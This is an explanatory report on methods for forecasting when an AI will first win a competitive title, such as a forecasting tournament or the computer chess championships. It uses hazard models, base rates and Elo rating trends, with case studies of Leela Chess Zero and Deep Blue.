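# Forecasting when an AI will first win a competitive title

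## What exactly is being forecast?

The Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. About two months earlier, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of this at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

For decades people have entered machines in human competitions or staged contests alongside them, first in chess and draughts and later in Go, crosswords, programming, mathematics and forecasting. An AI wins a title when the organiser of a named competition records it in first place. Organisers publish champions, scores and rules, and they hold most competitions repeatedly, with each edition having its own field of entrants. A forecaster can use that history to estimate the probability that an AI will win each future edition. The 15% was a community forecast, which combined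 the estimates of everyone who answered the question on the site. Events with a true chance of 15% happen about three times in twenty, so a single surprise does not prove such a forecast wrong.

When an AI will first win a title depends on more than ability. Someone has to build a system that is good enough, its makers have to want to enter it, and the organiser has to let it in. It then has to finish ahead of that year's field, and whoever settles the question has to accept the result as the kind of win the question meant. These events can happen years apart. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet none has been world champion, because the championship is open only to people.

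### Capability date and first win

This report distinguishes two dates. The capability date is when a system first exists that would be the favourite if it entered. The first win is the first edition in which an AI finishes first under a stated definition. The favourite is the entrant with the largest chance of winning, which may be well under half in a big field. An AI can therefore win before the capability date with some luck, or AIs may keep losing, or not enter, for years after it.

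Expert surveys usually concern only ability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 when AI would be able to do tasks from a list of 39. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to, so the date can fall up to a year before the system exists. One task had the short name "Win Putnam Math Competition", after the North American undergraduate contest, but its full description required only a performance as good as that of the best human entrants. Another was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. A laboratory could meet both descriptions without entering either event. The poker main event also has thousands of players, and even the strongest loses in most years, so "well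 enough to win" does not correspond to any particular chance of winning.

### The formula

For edition i of a competition, let e(i) be the chance that at least one AI enters, w(i) the chance that an AI wins, given that one has entered, and r(i) the chance that the win meets the definition in force, given that it happens. If several AIs enter, w(i) covers all of them together; only one entrant can come first, so their separate chances add up. The product of the three factors is the hazard of the edition:

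**h(i) = e(i) × w(i) × r(i)**

The word comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For time cut into intervals, Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, define the hazard as the probability that the event happens in an interval, given that it has not happened before. The patient gets through one interval with probability 1 − hazard, and through a run of them with the product of those probabilities. Editions of a competition make natural intervals. What "survives" here is the state in which no AI has yet won, which gives the second half of the formula:

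**chance of a first win by edition n = 1 − [(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))]**

Some invented numbers for a yearly competition:

| Edition | e | w | r | Hazard | Chance of a first win by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.432 | 0.578 |

The last figure is 1 − (0.920 × 0.808 × 0.568). If the AI becomes favourite only in the third edition, there is about a one in four chance that its first win comes before the capability date, and a 42% chance that it has still not won after the third edition. A forecaster who looked at ability alone, setting e and r to 1 throughout, would put the chance of a win by the third edition at 81% instead of 58%.

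The formula also works backwards, as a check on existing forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reported a 95% chance that a bot would win some Metaculus Cup before 2030, along with the 15% for one summer's cup. At three cups a year, that period includes about eleven editions. A constant hazard of 15% over eleven editions gives only an 83% chance. To reach 95%, the hazard has to average about 25% in the ten editions after the first, so the two forecasts imply that the forecasters expected the bots' chances to rise.

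The result is a curve that gives either the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. People's answers depend on which of the two they are asked for. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for probabilities at fixed dates and the other half for dates at fixed probabilities. For machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 34 years away in the fixed-date group and 17 years away in the fixed-probability group. It is safer to estimate the chance of an AI win at each edition of the competition, given no earlier win, and calculate the date from those estimates.

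### What it means to keep the factors apart

Multiplying e, w and r is exact if each factor is conditional on the ones before it, but errors arise when a forecaster estimates each one in isolation. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a well-known case in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which put Trump's overall chance at under 2%. After four stages, the same reasoning gave Trump a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has come through four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first assumed, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

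Entry and winning are linked in much the same way, because companies prefer to enter contests they expect to do well in. Suppose the best available system is equally likely to be strong or weak. Its makers would enter a strong system 90% of the time, and it would win 60% of the time. For a weak system, both figures are 10%. The chance of entry is then 50%, and the average chance of winning, ignoring who enters, is 35%. Multiplying those gives 17.5%, but the true chance that an AI enters and wins is 27.5%, because most of the systems entered are strong. The correct w, the chance of winning given entry, is 55%.

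The hazard for each edition should also reflect the fact that no AI won the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 50% in every edition (fast progress) or 10% in every edition (slow progress). The hazard for the first edition is the average, 30%. Keeping it at 30% for three editions gives a 66% chance of a first win in that time. But each edition without an AI winner is evidence for slow progress, so the hazard should fall to about 24% in the second edition and 19% in the third, which lowers the total chance to 57%. The forecaster can either update the hazards this way or calculate the total chance under each scenario and average the two.

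Too much caution is a smaller problem, but it can make the forecast too low. A forecaster who never sets any factor above 0.8 cannot reach a hazard above about 0.51, even when the outcome is obvious. When the rules clearly admit machines and a developer has already registered one, e should be close to 1.

### Resolution criteria

The factor r depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecasting question or a bet. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observe in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecasting target commonly has to be well specified, and open to unambiguous evaluation, to be of any value. This is harder to achieve when a competition's entrant is a machine, even though the organiser announces a winner. When Metaculus (2026) announced its summer tournament for bots, it also invited their makers to enter the Metaculus Cup, but ruled the bots out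 of the cup's prizes. The value of r is therefore close to 1 for a question about who tops the final ranking, but zero for a question about who takes the largest share of the prize money, however much the bots improve.

Even the ranking is open to dispute. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the bots' recent placings as "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests. Strictly, an exhibition is a contest, or an entry in one, that takes place alongside the official competition and cannot earn its title. A reader who shares the forecaster's view may prefer a question such as Metaculus' *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, which concerns a win over a team of professionals. The community forecast there stood at 98%, with 207 people taking part. That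 is close to the 95% for a cup win before 2030, but beating the professionals means outscoring a single strong team in some tournament, while winning the cup means finishing first among hundreds of entrants in a particular one.

Loose criteria can cost bettors money. Astral Codex Ten warns that people on prediction markets exploit criteria that do not match the common-sense meaning of the question. A forecaster should read the criteria before estimating anything, because they also determine which entries and victories count.

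### Ratings and expected scores

For w, the most convenient evidence in two-player games is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings matter. If a player leads an opponent by d points, the expected score, in the form that *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) uses for classical chess, is:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

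A player with a lead of 100 points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.64 for leads of 99 to 106 points. FIDE issues a new rating list on the first day of each month. To update a player's rating, it subtracts the expected score from the actual score for each game in the period, adds up the differences, and multiplies the sum by a factor, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400. It then adds the result to the old rating. At that level, a win in this example adds 3.6 points to the favourite's next rating, and a defeat subtracts 6.4.

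An expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, so 0.64 may mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses. It also differs from the chance of winning a title. If draws are impossible and games are independent, a player who wins 64% of single games wins a first-to-three match about 75% of the time. The estimate of w therefore has to account for the competition's format as well as the rating.

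Adding the same number to everyone's rating changes no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only within the group of players who earned their ratings against one another. A program rated 2900 from games against other programs is not necessarily stronger than a human rated 2850.

### Base rates and reference classes

Many competitions have no ratings, and a first win has no precedent in the same competition, so the forecaster has to use other past cases. The set of cases chosen is called the reference class, and the base rate is how often the event happened in that set. The class might be all editions of similar contests in which an AI took part, or all editions of this contest in which a newcomer had a chance at the title. These will give different base rates, and there is no formula for choosing between them. Narrowing the class makes its cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them.

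Leaving out competitions that no AI has won yet inflates the base rate for first wins. Suppose AIs entered three competitions and won the first at the third attempt and the second at the fifth, but have failed all four times in the last competition. That makes two first wins in twelve editions, a base rate of 17% per edition. Counting only the competitions AIs have won would give two in eight, or 25%. Statisticians call a case censored when observation ends before the event has happened, and Suresh and colleagues caution that leaving such cases out can bias the prediction. To avoid this, they give every case one row for each interval in which the event could still have happened. For competitions, that means a row for every edition up to and including the first win, or up to the present if there has been none.

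Base rates can inform e and r as well as w. For e, a base rate is how often organisers of comparable events have let machines enter. For r, it is how often they have put a machine's name on the official list of winners.

### What the records contain

| Record | What a forecaster can take from it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Champions | How often the title changes hands, and how often a newcomer takes it | w |
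| Scores | The distance between the best AI entrant and the winner | w |
| Placings | Where AI entrants finished, and in which editions they took part | w, e |
| Ratings | Expected scores against likely opponents | w |
| Qualifying results | Whether an AI has earned a place in the final, and how it did against part of the same field | e, w |
| Rules | Who may enter, how the scoring works, who may hold the title | e, w, r |

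A qualifying event is an earlier contest, division or ranking through which an entrant earns a place in the final. Its result is evidence of a system's strength, and a system that fails to qualify has no chance of the title that year.

The rules come last in the table, but they affect the other records too. FIDE lists only players registered by a national federation, unless its council approves an exception, and it does not rate matches in which one player is unrated. An unlisted program could therefore beat the world champion in a match and still have no official rating. Scoring rules can distort placings just as badly. Metaculus ranked the 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament by the sum of their scores over 297 questions, partly to reward bots that answered more of them. Two bots with top-five average scores answered only 137 and 51 questions and finished 21st and 41st. Their placings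 alone would make them look weak. Their averages suggest they were strong, but luck may explain much of that because they answered so few questions.

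## What does a list of past champions tell you about a first-time winner?

A list of champions is usually the easiest record to find, and the simplest method needs only a count of its entries. If a competition has had n editions and no entrant of the new kind has won any of them, the chance that one wins the next edition is:

**hazard of the next edition = 1 / (n + 2)**

This is the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827). It assumes that the hazard is the same in every edition and that the forecaster, knowing nothing about its value, starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

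If the hazard is h, the chance of n editions without a win is (1 − h)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of h from 0 to 1. The chance of n + 1 editions without a win likewise averages 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that a run of n editions without a win continues for one more. The chance that the run ends at the next edition is therefore 1/(n + 2).

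The same division gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) for a first win within the next m editions. This chance reaches one half when m = n + 1, so a forecaster who relies on the rule will always put the even-odds point about as far in the future as the first edition is in the past.

Adding two imaginary editions to the list, one with a win and one without, and then taking the frequency of wins gives the same answer. For a new competition that is 1/2, which is far too high for most titles. If similar competitions suggest a base rate of one in ten, a forecaster can instead add ten imaginary editions with one win among them, which gives 1/(n + 10) after n real editions without a win. After two real editions the two versions give 1/4 and 1/12. After forty they give 1/42 and 1/50, so the starting assumption hardly matters.

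### A test on computer chess

In December 2017 Google announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, then the leading chess engine (chess-playing program). Google did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers built a similar open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela). On 9 July 2018 Metaculus opened a question on when Leela or another self-learning engine would take the world computer chess title, and 91 people forecast the date. The question named the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an engine-only tournament that has run since 2010.

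A TCEC season lasts a few months and, since Season 11, has consisted of a series of divisions played from lowest to highest. In the seasons that matter here, the top two engines in each lower division went straight into the next one, and the top two in the Premier Division played a 100-game final, so a new engine could go from the lowest division to the title in a single season.

| Season | Year | Champion | Runner-up | Final |
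|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010–11 | Houdini | Rybka | 23.5–16.5 |
| 2 | 2011 | Houdini | Rybka | 22–18 |
| 3 | 2011 | (unfinished) | | |
| 4 | 2013 | Houdini | Stockfish | 25–23 |
| 5 | 2013 | Komodo | Stockfish | 25–23 |
| 6 | 2014 | Stockfish | Komodo | 35.5–28.5 |
| 7 | 2014 | Komodo | Stockfish | 33.5–30.5 |
| 8 | 2015 | Komodo | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 |
| 9 | 2016 | Stockfish | Houdini | 54.5–45.5 |
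| 10 | 2017 | Houdini | Komodo | 53–47 |
| 11 | 2018 | Stockfish | Houdini | 59–41 |
| 12 | 2018 | Stockfish | Komodo | 60–40 |
| 13 | 2018 | Stockfish | Komodo | 55–45 |
| 14 | 2018–19 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 |
| 16 | 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 |
| 18–29 | 2020–26 | Stockfish | Leela (10 times), KomodoDragon, Reckless | |

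The organisers later disqualified Houdini over allegations of plagiarism and annulled the results of its newer versions, including the Season 10 title. The table still includes those results because a forecaster in 2019 would have counted them.

After fourteen seasons without a self-learning champion, the rule gives 1/16, or about 6%, for Season 15. Leaving out the unfinished Season 3 gives 1/15. The choice of starting point matters much more. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Leela was the first engine with a deep neural network to enter TCEC, in Season 12. Self-learning engines had therefore competed in three seasons, and counting only those gives 1/5. The longer count includes years when nobody had such an engine to enter. It estimates e × w, the chance that such an engine enters and wins, as if e and w had both stayed the same since 2010. By early 2019 Leela's entry was close to certain,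 so only w was still in doubt.

### What else is on the list

The names and scores on the list support several other base rates. Each figure below leaves out the first season, which had no predecessor.

| What happened in a season | Before Season 15 | Up to Season 29 |
|---|---|---|
| The title changed hands | 6 of 12 | 10 of 27 |
| An engine won its first title | 2 of 12 | 3 of 27 |
| The previous runner-up won | 4 of 12 | 7 of 27 |
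| The previous runner-up reached the final again | 8 of 12 | 19 of 27 |

Before Season 15 the list contained seven reigns, which lasted 3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 4 seasons. The average is just under two, but Stockfish's four-season reign was still going and could get longer. Four of the six changes of champion returned the title to a former champion. Only three engines had held the title since 2013, and the last first-time winner came in Season 6. A forecaster who knew only that the title changed hands half the time would have overestimated any newcomer's chances.

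Leela belonged to several reference classes, each giving a different chance of winning Season 15. For a self-learning engine, the rule gave 6%. Engines without a title had won in 2 of 12 cases (17%), and previous runners-up in 4 of 12 (33%). Chessdom's *Chess bits*, a preview by the tournament's organiser, counted 44 engines in the field, and an equal share for each would be about 2%. The runner-up figure deserves the most weight because it is the only one that reflects the entrant's recent play, though it rests on only twelve cases. The list gives little evidence that a narrow defeat is a better sign than a heavy one, since only one of the three runners-up who had lost a final by three wins or fewer took the next title.

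### What the previous final and the ladder implied

| Season | Rule of succession beforehand | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/13 | 2 points from 28 games in Division 4 |
| 13 | 1/14 | First in Division 4 with 20 from 28; then 16 from 28 in Division 3 and no promotion |
| 14 | 1/15 | From Division 3 to the final; lost it 49.5–50.5 |
| 15 | 1/16 | Second in the Premier Division without losing a game; won the final 53.5–46.5 |

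Leela won only one game in Season 12, when its opponent crashed. Within about ten months, it had lost a final by one point. The estimate still fell every season because the rule assumes a constant hazard, so last place and a one-point loss in the final both count as a season without a win.

Leela's chances can be estimated from the Season 14 final against Stockfish, in which it won 9 games, drew 81 and lost 10. If they played another hundred independent games with the same odds, Leela would score 49.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. It would win about 41% of such finals if tied matches were split evenly. Leela would first have to reach the next final, which eight of the twelve earlier runners-up had done. Even if it had gained nothing on Stockfish since February, its chance of winning the title would be about 8/12 × 41%, or 27%, which is over four times the rule's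 figure.

The ladder made that last assumption look too cautious. An engine that had just climbed from Division 3 to the final in one season was probably still improving. In a long match with many draws, small gains in strength change the odds a great deal, as the Elo formula shows:

| Leela's gain on Stockfish since Season 14 | Average score in 100 games | Chance of winning the final |
|---|---|---|
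| 0 Elo points | 49.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 50.9 | 67% |
| 20 | 52.4 | 86% |
| 35 | 54.5 | 98% |

*Competition Season!* (2019), which Leela Chess Zero's developers posted as the final began, put the new network about 35 points above the one that had lost in Season 14. That figure compared two versions of Leela, and Stockfish had also been changing, so the gain on Stockfish could have been smaller. The final score of 53.5–46.5 corresponds to a gain of about 28 points, although luck alone could shift that figure by about 15 either way.

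Other results from the spring pointed in the same direction. Leela had won the last two TCEC Cups, knockout events held alongside the seasons. *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019), the season's official report, records that Leela also beat Stockfish 3.5–2.5 over their six games in the Premier Division. Stockfish still finished the division two points ahead because it won more often against the weaker of its seven opponents, but in the final it would face only Leela. The report adds that Stockfish was no longer the favourite in a straw poll before the final, probably because the previous final had been so close and people expected Leela to have improved more.

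A starting point of 1/16 is still not absurd, but it was a poor estimate for March 2019 because much better evidence about the same engine was available by then. In July 2018, when Leela was still at the bottom of the lowest division, the rule gave a 3/16 chance (19%) of a self-learning champion within three seasons, which was reasonable.

### A hazard that rises

If the hazard is constant, meaning an AI has the same chance of a first win at every edition, a forecaster can learn from each edition without a win only that this chance is probably lower than it seemed. A constant hazard suits a lottery, or a title that depends on some fixed and unknown quality of the entrants. It is the wrong assumption for an AI whose makers improve it between editions, because its chance of winning rises as it closes the gap with the best rival.

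A rising hazard changes the forecast little over the first few seasons but a lot over ten. Suppose that in July 2018 a forecaster had set the hazard at 2% for the next season and raised it by five percentage points each season after that. These numbers are invented, but a low start and a steady rise were reasonable for an engine that, according to the question, had improved in a few weeks from the level of a strong club player to nearly beating a grandmaster in a match. The chance of a first win within three seasons is then 20%, almost the same as the rule's 19%. Within ten seasons, about as many as TCEC completed before the question's deadline, the chance is 95%, compared with 43% under the rule.

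Estimates of how fast the hazard should rise have to come from ratings and their trends. The list of champions can only show that the hazard does not have to keep rising. Leela won again in Season 17, but then Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their engine. *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship* (Haworth and Hernandez) describes the Season 19 final as the first between two engines with neural networks. Stockfish won it and has not lost a season since. A challenger's chances depend on its lead over the champion, which can shrink if the champion copies the method that made the challenger strong.

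Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, won in Season 29 (January to April 2026). No engine has won its first title in the fourteen seasons since Leela did, so the rule again gives a 1/16 chance of a new champion in Season 30. This time the previous final suggests a lower chance. Reckless lost its first final 41–59, and an engine with the same chances in each game would win a second such match about 1% of the time. Some other newcomer might do better, and Reckless may improve as quickly as Leela did. Still, the 1/16 that was much too low for Leela in 2019 is probably too high for Reckless.

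### Which title, and which engines?

The forecast also depended on r, the chance that a win would meet the definition. The question's title referred to "the world computer chess title", and at least three events awarded a title that could fit that description. The closest in name was the World Computer Chess Championship, run by the International Computer Games Association. Leela came seventh of eight there in July 2018, days after the question opened. At the association's 2022 event in Vienna, Komodo Dragon won the main championship and Leela shared the separate speed chess title. The association announced that the 2024 championship would be the last.

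Chess.com has a rival event, the Computer Chess Championship. Chess for All Ages (2019), a chess blog, reported in April 2019 that Leela was the surprise winner of the event's seventh edition, convincingly ahead of Stockfish. The blog described the win as a symbolic end to the dominance of traditional engines, but said that a TCEC title was needed to confirm it and would come sooner or later.

Metaculus's resolution criteria named TCEC as the event and required a program "trained almost entirely via self-play", meaning one that was below Elo 1000 when its training began. If no such engine had won by 1 June 2022, the answer would be "never".

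Leela fitted this description. Its developers used endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces, to correct some of the results of its training games, but the word "almost" allows for that. A forecaster who required pure self-play could not have counted Leela's victory.

Three other engines could have caused more trouble:

- **AllieStein** also used a neural network, but its makers trained it by supervised learning, in which a network learns from existing examples instead of from its own play. It rose from Division 4 to fourth place in the Premier Division in Season 15, and lost the next final to Stockfish. It would have qualified under a question about neural networks, but not under this one.
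- **DeusX** finished second to Leela in Division 4 of Season 13, with 18.5 points to Leela's 20, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 13*. The organisers banned it as a clone of Leela. Had they let it stay and had it won, someone would have had to decide whether a copy of a self-learning engine is itself self-learning.
- **Stockfish** had won eight titles before it used a neural network, so the engine as a whole was far above Elo 1000 when that training began. The criteria anticipated such a case, mentioning top engines with enough built-in structure to play decently before any self-play. Someone who counted only the new network as "the system" might have argued otherwise.

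AllieStein and DeusX never won a season, and Stockfish won none with a neural network until after Leela's first title, so the date of the first win depends mainly on the choice of event:

| Reading | First win |
|---|---|
| TCEC season title, engine trained by self-play (the question as written) | Leela, May 2019 |
| TCEC season title, any engine with a neural network | Leela, May 2019 |
| TCEC season title, traditional engine with a neural network added | Stockfish, October 2020 |
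| TCEC season title, AllieStein or DeusX | No win up to Season 29 |
| TCEC Cup | Leela, January 2019 |
| Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship | Leela, April 2019 |
| World Computer Chess Championship | Not Leela in 2018 or 2022 |

Some accounts say Season 15 ended on 12 May 2019, but the abstract of *TCEC15* gives 28 May, and only the later date is possible. The final began on 10 May, and its hundred games averaged 4.15 hours of clock time, so it lasted at least seventeen days. On 27 May, Chess for All Ages reported that Leela was seven wins ahead with six games left. Leela then had 50.5 of the 100 available points, so it had already secured the title. Metaculus resolved the question on 6 June.

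## Can rating trends date the moment an AI overtakes the champion?

If the best program gains roughly the same number of Elo points every year, a forecaster can extend the trend until it meets the champion's rating. The result is an estimate of the capability date, because two players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 against each other. There are five steps:

1. Plot the rating of the best program in each year, on the same scale as the champion's.
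2. Fit a straight line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope is the program's yearly gain.
3. Estimate the champion's yearly gain in the same way, or assume that it is zero.
4. Divide the gap between the two by the rate at which it is closing.
5. Put an interval round the date to allow for the scatter of the points and for doubt about the slope.

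The fourth step is a single formula:

**years to the crossing = (champion's rating − program's rating) / (program's yearly gain − champion's yearly gain)**

### Chess, with and without hindsight

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019. In 1983 the best program was at master level, rated about 2250. Garry Kasparov, who became world champion two years later, was rated about 2800 at the time of his matches against computers. At 37.6 points a year, closing the 550-point gap would take 14.6 years, which gives a date of 1997. In May of that year IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5.

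This calculation relies on hindsight, because the slope includes 22 years of data from after the match. The ratings since 2006 also come only from games between computers. The starting point is a matter of choice too. The Bell Laboratories machine Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and starting from 2200 instead of 2250 moves the date to the end of 1998.

A fairer test uses only ratings that people knew at the time. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, gave a short history of the best programs. MacHack reached the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966. A program from Northwestern University passed 2000 in 1979, and Belle passed 2200 in 1983. Their own machine, Deep Thought, had a rating of 2552 by the summer of 1990. Least-squares lines through these points give the following dates:

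| Ratings used | Yearly gain | Line reaches 2800 | Line reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, up to 1983 | 40.5 | 1998 | 2000 |
| Four, up to 1990 | 43.4 | 1996 | 1998 |

The last column is the better comparison. Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's record about 500 points below 3400, or roughly 2900, which must also be on the American scale because his international rating peaked at 2851 in 1999 (Prost, 2012, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*).

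The line through the first three points stayed accurate for a few years. It predicted a rating of 2386 for 1988, and Time's *In Chicago Playing Hitech Computer Chess* reported 2376 for Hitech, one of the strongest machines of the late 1980s. Deep Thought then reached its rating about two years earlier than the line predicted.

To estimate a range of dates, a forecaster can draw a 95% prediction band around the trend line and find when its edges cross 2900. With all four points, they cross in 1993 and 2006. Even this range is probably too narrow, because four points are very few and the calculation assumes that the trend stays straight.

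A program's chance of beating the champion rises gradually as its rating passes the champion's. At 43 points a year, a program is 100 points behind a little over two years before it catches up. If draws were impossible, its chance of winning a six-game match outright would be 13% when it was 100 points behind, 34% when the ratings were equal, and 63% when it was 100 points ahead. A forecaster can use these figures as w for a match in the corresponding year.

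### What people forecast before 1997

The best-known early forecast was a bet, described in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). In August 1968, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and his colleague Donald Michie each took half the bet.

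McCarthy's date fitted the rating trend at the time, though that trend rests on two rough estimates. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, rates the best program at 800 in 1956. A rise to 1500 by 1966 is 70 points a year. At that pace, programs would have reached Levy's rating of 2440 in 1979, but progress soon slowed to about 40 points a year.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, then the best program, by 3.5–1.5. A program rated 2000 would be expected to score only 0.4 points in five games against him, so Chess 4.7 did better than its rating suggested.

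The line through all four later ratings reaches 2440 in 1988. Levy lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989 (Marsland and Schaeffer 1990, foreword). McCarthy correctly predicted that a program would beat Levy, but his date was eleven years too early. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast of a computer champion within ten years missed by even more.

By the late 1980s there were many forecasts for the world champion himself:

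| Forecast | Made in | Method | Date for beating the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Berliner, Hitech's developer | 1989 | Judgement | By 1992 |
| 43 experts and strong players | 1989 | Judgement | Median about 2000, mean 2005 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Planned computer speed | Perhaps 1992 |
| L. Stephen Coles, trend | 1994 | Two straight lines | 1997 |
| L. Stephen Coles, adjusted | 1994 | IBM's plans | 1994 |
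| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | Straight line | 1997 |

Berliner's forecast appeared in a newspaper chess column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*. The survey took place at the 1989 computer championship, and Edwards (1993) reproduced its figures in a newsgroup post. Hsu answered 1994, Levy answered 2014, and one person answered "never", which the mean excludes.

*Computer Chess*, Coles's article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, extended the rating trends of machines and the best human players to find when they would cross. Machines had gained 40 points a year and the best humans 2, which put the crossing in 1997 at a rating of about 2820. Coles warned that the trend might not stay straight, then moved his forecast up to 1994 because IBM expected to finish a much faster machine, but the original date of 1997 turned out to be right.

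In the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the best programs' ratings from 1965 and also arrived at 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say most forecasts of AI progress have done badly and call this one an exception, suggesting that the specific target and accepted measure helped. Russell and Norvig were also forecasting only two years ahead. The line through the ratings up to 1983 is a harder test because it forecasts further ahead, and it missed by one to three years.

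### Computing power instead of time

Ratings rose in a straight line because computers got faster at a steady rate. Each extra ply (one move by one side) that a chess program looks ahead takes about six times as much work. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points, so ten times the computing power should add about 1.3 plies, or 257 points. Thompson and colleagues measured a gain of 242 points for the same increase, across six decades of programs. The computing power that programs used grew by 38% a year on average, enough to account for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

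A forecaster can plot ratings against the logarithm of computing power, estimate how much computing power an AI needs to match the champion, and then predict when somebody will pay for it. This helps when spending is about to change, because a forecaster who extrapolates ratings over time assumes that spending will keep growing as before.

Hsu and colleagues used this method in 1990. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had recently performed at about 2600. They planned a machine that would examine a billion a second, 1,333 times as many, which would let it search four plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, they forecast a rating of 3400.

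The weak point was the 200 points. Ken Thompson, Belle's designer, had found in experiments that the gain from each ply fell once a program passed 2000, as Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports. Coles put it at about 100 points above master level. Here is what each figure implies for a machine that has to gain 300 points on Deep Thought to draw level with Kasparov:

| Assumed gain | Extra speed needed | Positions per second |
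|---|---|---|
| 242 points per tenfold speed | 17 times | 13 million |
| 200 points per ply | 15 times | 11 million |
| 100 points per ply | 216 times | 160 million |

Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second when it won. The lowest estimate of the rating gain gave by far the most accurate prediction, so it is safer to use the most recent gains near the champion's level than an average over the whole history.

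Even a correct estimate of the speed would not have been enough to predict the date. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (Horgan, 1996), the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, admitted that the project had taken longer than expected. The team had just lost to Kasparov 4–2 with a 32-node computer. A 128-node computer stood in the same building, but using it would have stopped all the other research there.

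### Which ratings can be compared?

Ratings from games between programs are plentiful, but a forecaster who treats them as human ratings can get the date wrong by years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports gains of about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which rates programs on their games against one another. Using 50 instead of 37.6 in the first calculation moves the crossing from 1997 to 1994. The rating gap between two programs also depends on which opponents they play. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, two versions of Stockfish were 379 points apart on a list with many engines, but 631 points apart when they played only each other.

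The organisers of these lists also revise them. In 2012 the top engines on one list all lost around 200 points at once, although the programs had not got worse. A forecaster who mistook that for a real decline would have been wrong by about five years of progress.

Games against humans avoid the problem of scale, but there are seldom enough of them. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives Deep Thought a rating of over 2650 for 25 games in 1988, about 100 points more than its official rating in 1990. Chance could explain the difference, because a rating from 25 games has a standard error of up to 70 points, which is about a year and a half of progress. The humans also may not have been trying their hardest. Joseph Hoane, a programmer on the Deep Blue team, complained that grandmasters do not give their best unless money is at stake.

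The 1997 match had only six games. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 points, with a standard error of at least 100, so it does not establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the same point and dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list and passed Kasparov's record of 2851. But this compares a rating from games between machines with one from games between humans. The crossing probably happened between 1997 and 2006, and neither the match nor the ratings can narrow the date much further.

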